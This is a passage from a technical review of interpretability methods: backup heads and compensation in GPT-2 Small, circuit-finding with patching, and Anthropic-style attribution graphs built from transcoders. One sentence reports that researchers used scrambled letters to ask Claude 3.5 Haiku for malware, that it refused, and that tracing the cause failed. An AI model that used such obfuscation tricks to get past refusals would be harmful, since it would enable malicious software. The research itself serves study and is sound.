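L9H0, L10H1 and L10H10 are three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers, but removing the name movers barely changes their effects. One likely reason they are listed as backups is that Wang and colleagues selected heads by their direct effect after the knockout, not by how much that effect had grown. Wang and colleagues also measured only the direct route to the output, whereas these figures include effects through later heads.

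The largest change is in L10H7, a negative name mover, which goes from lowering the logit difference by 1.25 to raising it by 0.27. This shift is larger than the combined change in all eight backup heads (about 1.06).

A head's own interaction would not have predicted these results. L10H10's effect does not grow when the name movers are removed, although its clearly negative interaction might suggest redundancy with them. L11H2 has an interaction of only 0.002, yet removing the name movers changes its effect by 0.60. The single-head interaction adds up a head's relations with everything else, so opposite relations can cancel.

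The same problem occurs with MLPs on another task, greater-than. In GPT-2 Small, removing MLP 1 lowers the difference between the average logits of valid and invalid years by 0.374, and removing MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517. Removing both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate effects.

### Backups that were already at work

The change in L10H7 suggests that some compensation occurs because a head opposes the correct answer less, rather than because it starts to support it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this explains compensation in general. They had four models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, judge whether statements were true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the answer's total effect. They then varied the signal in those neurons from its value for the right answer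 (λ = 1), through a neutral midpoint (λ = 0), to its value for the wrong answer (λ = −1).

If later components were dormant backups, their contribution should stay flat until the signal became too weak, and then rise. Most instead followed a nearly straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

The slope γ measures how strongly a component responds to the main neurons. A component with a negative slope becomes more helpful as the main signal weakens. Of 81 later components that the main neurons could affect, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were negative. One neuron in Llama 3 went from −0.10 at rest to +0.25 under a strong enough disturbance. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths fairly well. In this experiment, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that the researchers checked.

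In the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, all with negative slopes. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the reported backup behaviour is the release of a coupling already active in the intact model. This explanation fits L10H7 and L11H2 well. The evidence that one mechanism accounts for all compensation is weaker, since three of the ten heads did not follow the line and the main experiments cover a single task. The components also came from a list chosen for their links to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion with negative slopes may not hold for other components.

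### Test models with almost no interactions

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers whose correct circuit is known in advance. The tool Tracr makes such models by compiling a short program into transformer weights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked all 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench benchmark repository. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was still zero in nearly half the cases where patching a component changed the output.

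This is because Tracr stores each variable of the program in its own perpendicular subspace, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A component can therefore interact with something else only if a later operation uses both, for example to compare two counts.

A method that scores components one at a time can succeed much more easily on these compiled models than on GPT-2, because noising and denoising agree in most of them and they have few redundant or conditional components to miss. Good results on compiled models are therefore weak evidence that a method will find backup heads. Such models can still expose other faults, such as a gradient that inaccurately estimates a curved response to a single variable.

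### Combining both directions of patching

Testing every group of heads would find these components, but there are a great many groups. The 144 heads of GPT-2 Small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and the three name movers are just one of those groups. The 26 heads in the circuit alone have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues could find the backups because they already had a hypothesis about which heads did the same job.

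Chen and colleagues propose running a circuit-finding method once with noising and once with denoising, then comparing the edges it selects:

| Selected by noising | Selected by denoising | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | AND |
| No | Yes | OR |
| Yes | Yes | Additive |

For edge attribution patching, the researchers add the score from the clean run's gradient to the score from the corrupted run's gradient. This takes one more backward pass, however many edges the model has. On IOI, greater-than and a grammar task in GPT-2 Small, removing the combined circuits did more damage than removing noising-only circuits of the same size, and the difference was largest for edge attribution patching. With that method, the combined circuits were also more faithful than the noising-only ones, but the two were about equally faithful with the other two methods tested. The researchers concede that their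 contribution is mainly theoretical.

On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the AND and OR labels roughly matched the effects of removing edges. Removing one edge of an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one edge of an OR gate did little. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, and AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions.

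However, the labels depend on each method's cut-off. If noising selects 150 edges and denoising selects 100, at least 50 edges are labelled AND regardless of what they do in the model. Chen and colleagues therefore select the same number of edges in each direction. But this forces the numbers of AND and OR edges to be equal, because edges found in both directions count equally towards each total.

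Some relationships fit none of the three gates. MacLeod and colleagues give the example of exclusive or, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so changing one input reverses the effect of the other. L11H2's effect similarly reverses when the name movers are gone. Its noising and pure effects are almost identical (−0.359 and −0.361), so the same scheme applied to heads would classify it as additive. A fully dormant backup would not appear in either circuit.

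### Searching for backups of a known group

Once researchers know an important group of heads, they can look for its backups without testing every combination. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure how much removing each other head changes the output, first in the intact model and then with the known group already removed. A head scores highly as a possible backup if its effect is larger once the group is gone. With the three name movers as the known group, 141 heads remain. The method needs two runs for each of them and two shared reference runs, for a total of 284 per batch of prompts.

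They compared this with other methods by how well each separated the eight documented backup heads from the rest. The score is an AUC, so 0.5 is chance:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.581 |
| Removing one head at a time | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 |
| AtP* with GradDrop | 0.665 |
| Growth after removing the name movers | 0.941 |

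The gradient methods performed about as well as exact removal of single heads, which suggests that inaccurate gradients were not the main obstacle. Comparing AtP* scores before and after removing the name movers raised the method's result to 0.938. Gong and colleagues also proved that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-removal effect in the intact model as an irrelevant component, so no score computed from those three quantities alone can distinguish them.

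The result depends on knowing which group of heads to remove. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40. The method also relies on effects growing in size, so it may miss components that compensate by ceasing to oppose the answer. For example, L10H7's effect on the logit difference shrinks in size from 1.25 to 0.27 when the name movers are removed, but it also changes sign, which makes the head the largest source of compensation in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements.

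## Attribution graphs that freeze attention

Attribution patching approximates a non-linear model with a gradient, which introduces error. Attribution graphs avoid that error by first rewriting the model, for one prompt, so that its features affect one another linearly. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) for an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph gives the exact effects between features in the rewritten model, but the original model may reach the same answer in a different way.

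### Building the substitute

An SAE describes an activation but not how the model computed it. A transcoder is a similar network that reads an MLP's input and predicts its output, so it can take the MLP's place. Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

feature = JumpReLU(encoder · residual stream)

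MLP output ≈ sum of feature × decoder, over features in this layer and earlier ones

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, of which an average of 235 were active.

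With transcoders in place of its MLPs, the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, because the test included only those on which the original's prediction was correct but had less than 80% confidence. Errors also build up, since each layer's features are computed from activations that earlier errors have changed.

To close the gap on a given prompt, the researchers build what they call a local replacement model:

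1. Replace every MLP with the transcoder.
2. Fix the attention patterns and the denominators in layer normalisation at their values in the original model's run on that prompt.
3. At each layer and token, add a constant error term equal to the MLP's true output minus the transcoder's prediction.

On that prompt, the result has exactly the same activations and output as the original. This match is not evidence that the transcoder is good, because even a transcoder that always predicted zero would match, with the error terms making up the whole difference.

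### Why attribution between features is exact

A head with fixed attention weights only takes a weighted average and applies linear maps. Normalisation with a fixed denominator only multiplies by a constant. Every route from one feature to another that does not pass through a third feature is therefore linear, and the edge from feature s to feature t is

edge = activation of s × weight from s to t

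The weight is the gradient of t's input with respect to s, with the attention patterns and denominators held constant. This gradient is the same everywhere, unlike in attribution patching, so there are no higher-order terms. The edges into a feature, including those from tokens and error terms, add up to its input before the threshold. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had used transcoders to build a strictly linear graph of this kind and left the attention patterns to a separate analysis.

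### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Haiku gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. The researchers sorted the active features into groups by hand and found these connections:

- Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
- Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals.
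- The Texas and capital-name features both promote "Austin", directly and through a group of "say Austin" features.
- A direct edge also runs from Dallas to "say Austin", so the two-step route exists alongside a shortcut.

They then changed these features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features switched off and Haiku named other state capitals, mainly Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). They also set the Texas features to minus two times their normal value and added features for another place, taken from a similar prompt:

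| Added features | Strength | New answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

This is good evidence that Haiku uses a representation of the place to choose the capital. It is weaker evidence about the sizes of the edges, because the researchers pushed features well beyond their normal values. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they need such strong interventions because their features capture only part of each mechanism.

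### Where the non-linearity went

Some of it is in the thresholds. Suppose features A and B each have an edge of 1 into feature C, so that C's input is 2. The effect of removing A depends on C's threshold:

| C's threshold | Edge from A | C with A | C without A | Change in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

The edges are the same in both rows, but with the higher threshold, C activates only when both inputs are active, like the AND gates in the previous section. Each edge gives the exact change in C's input, which can differ from the change in C's activation.

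Thresholds also let a graph represent arithmetic that a simple sum cannot. A feature's input is the sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, so a feature that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore needs an intermediate step to recognise a total of 5. In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, that step consists of "lookup" features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues regard this as the best outcome, because researchers can trace the non-linear interaction as a path through the graph. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9. But suppressing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, whereas adding 6 and 6 would have given 92.

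Features below their thresholds do not appear in the graph, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku invents an answer, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" features are off. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up Michael Batkin.

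Freezing attention removes a larger part of the computation. It makes the gradient for a query or key exactly zero on every prompt, whereas a saturated softmax only makes it very small. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph shows only that the second "Sally" comes from the first. It doesn't show that the heads attended to the first "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. In multiple-choice questions, the graph likewise traces the answer "B" to the letter B among the options without showing how the model determined that B was correct. Ameisen and colleagues say they found many prompts on which this makes the graphs "essentially useless".

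The error terms contain whatever the transcoder failed to learn. They have no incoming edges, so tracing stops when it reaches one. In one test, researchers used scrambled letters to ask Haiku for malware, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and they could not trace what had caused the refusal.

Finally, the attention patterns, denominators and error terms all come from a single run, so the substitute is guaranteed to behave like the original only on that input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere. They also describe a worse possibility, in which the transcoder has learned a linear shortcut that usually gives the MLP's output but computes it differently, so that the graph looks complete but is wrong.

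### How much the graphs leave out

The largest transcoders had a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5% on the 18-layer model and 21.7% on Haiku. Two further scores measure how much the error terms matter in a graph. Completeness is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features and tokens, not error terms. The replacement score is stricter, and counts only influence that can be traced from the answer all the way back to the prompt's tokens. For one example prompt on the 18-layer model, the scores were:

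| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Path length may explain most of the gap in the second column. On another prompt, the average path from token to answer had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. About 60% of the influence would remain after 2.3 steps if each step kept 80%, and about 40% after 3.7 steps if each kept 78%.

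Shorter paths are easier to read but may be less accurate. For an analogy between Zagreb and Copenhagen, the graph from separate transcoders contained a seven-step chain through Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into features in the first layer. The longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if this also happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it.

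The graphs that people read leave out still more, because the standard pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and lowers completeness by about 20%. On an acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, and the standard version with 55 nodes had 0.70.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making these graphs for models with public weights, and other groups have since trained their own transcoders. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The transcoders explained only 70 to 80% of the variance in what they were trained to reconstruct, so a transcoder can have high completeness without reproducing the MLPs closely.

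*Circuit-Diff* (2026) describes a more demanding test, which changed one fact in a model's weights and kept the transcoder trained on the unedited model. On prompts about the changed fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, while completeness fell by only 0.06. Neither changed much on prompts about neighbouring facts. Fine-tuning the transcoder on the edited model's activations for general text did not restore the replacement score. The local replacement model still matches the edited model's output because larger error terms make up the difference, so the replacement score is more useful than the output for detecting that a transcoder is out of date.

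### How often interventions agree

Ameisen and colleagues do not give a success rate for their interventions. The closest figure comes from 20 prompts on which they switched off each feature in the graph in turn and measured the change in later features. The sizes of these changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted. The comparison used absolute values, so it did not test whether the graph predicted the signs correctly.

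The test setup also guarantees part of this agreement. During the test, the researchers froze attention in the original model and held the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer. Under those conditions, one feature's direct effect on another must nearly match the edge between them in the graph. If the graph has A activating B and B activating C, the informative result is how suppressing A affects C.

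In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the original model and the local replacement model and compared the results layer by layer. One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew quickly over further layers, especially in the size of the response, and larger transcoders did somewhat worse. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen denominators cause the differences, since the original model can rescale an activation that has grown and the replacement model cannot.

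The case studies used an easier test. They mostly changed whole groups of features, checked only the direction of the effects, and often used whichever layer gave the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the Dallas graph primarily explains the substitute. The paper compares the substitute to a model organism in biology, whose results apply to another species only if the two are alike in the relevant way. Matching outputs cannot establish this, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. Ameisen and colleagues had already acknowledged that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might work differently from the model. To address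 this, they intervened on the original model and measured the effects on its output, as the paper acknowledges. These interventions support the claim that Haiku uses the Texas features, but they are weaker evidence for the particular route from Texas to Austin, since several routes could produce the same change in output.

Methods other than transcoders can also rely on error terms. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews one that builds feature circuits from linearised interventions. The circuits small enough for its developers to interpret had a faithfulness of only 0.21, and removing the error terms for the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

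### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added an account of why heads attend where they do. Suppose features with strengths f₁, f₂, … and directions u₁, u₂, … make up the residual stream at the query's token, and features with strengths g₁, g₂, … and directions v₁, v₂, … make it up at the key's token. A head's attention score before the softmax is then

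score = Σ fᵢ gⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

where W combines the head's query and key weights and the sum runs over all pairs of features.

The decomposition is exact, but every term is a product of two feature activations, one from each token. As with xy in the first section, scoring the two features separately would count their joint effect twice, so Kamath and colleagues score the pair. The lists of pairs are long because, with 100 active features at each token, a single head has 10,000 pairs for every two tokens.

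The method also explains only the attention score, not the attention weight. The weight depends on the scores of competing tokens as well, and it barely changes once the softmax is saturated. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet automatically identify what kept a head from attending elsewhere.

They also had to work out which heads carried each edge. The number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so they trained an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. But unlike transcoder features, SAE features do not bypass the MLPs, so attribution through an MLP again depends on a local gradient, with the same risks as in attribution patching.

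The clearest benefit came from asking Haiku whether a banana is yellow or red. It answers "Yes" to yellow and "No" to red. In both graphs, the features that judged the statement received similar inputs from the word "banana", which did not explain the different answers. The difference was in the heads that carried those inputs. One set attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another when it does not:

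| Pair of features | Score in "fits" heads | Score in "does not fit" heads |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow and banana | Raises | Lowers |
| Red and banana | Lowers | Raises |

Separate scores for colour and fruit could not work in general, because a head that scored yellow above red for bananas would do the same for cherries. To test this account, the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in these heads' queries only, and Haiku's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

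For "Aunt Sally", the relevant heads matched features for the name of an aunt or uncle in both the query and the key. Suppressing this feature in the keys stopped Haiku from repeating "Sally", but the researchers had to suppress it in 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to suppress it in fewer than half as many. They think other heads normally start attending to "Sally" to compensate, much as the backup heads do in GPT-2 Small. Freezing attention can therefore hide a model's backup heads even in an intervention on the original model.

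On the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the right option, and moving those features to another option changed Haiku's choice. The researchers could not fully trace how Haiku had identified the right answer, because error terms obscured the inputs that came from other tokens.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* offers a way to shorten the lists of feature pairs. The method looks for small subspaces where a head's queries and keys align, and some of the subspaces it finds correspond to categories of meaning. This could help where many pairs reflect one simple relation, as in the line-break study, where a single rotation accounted for 100 feature pairs.
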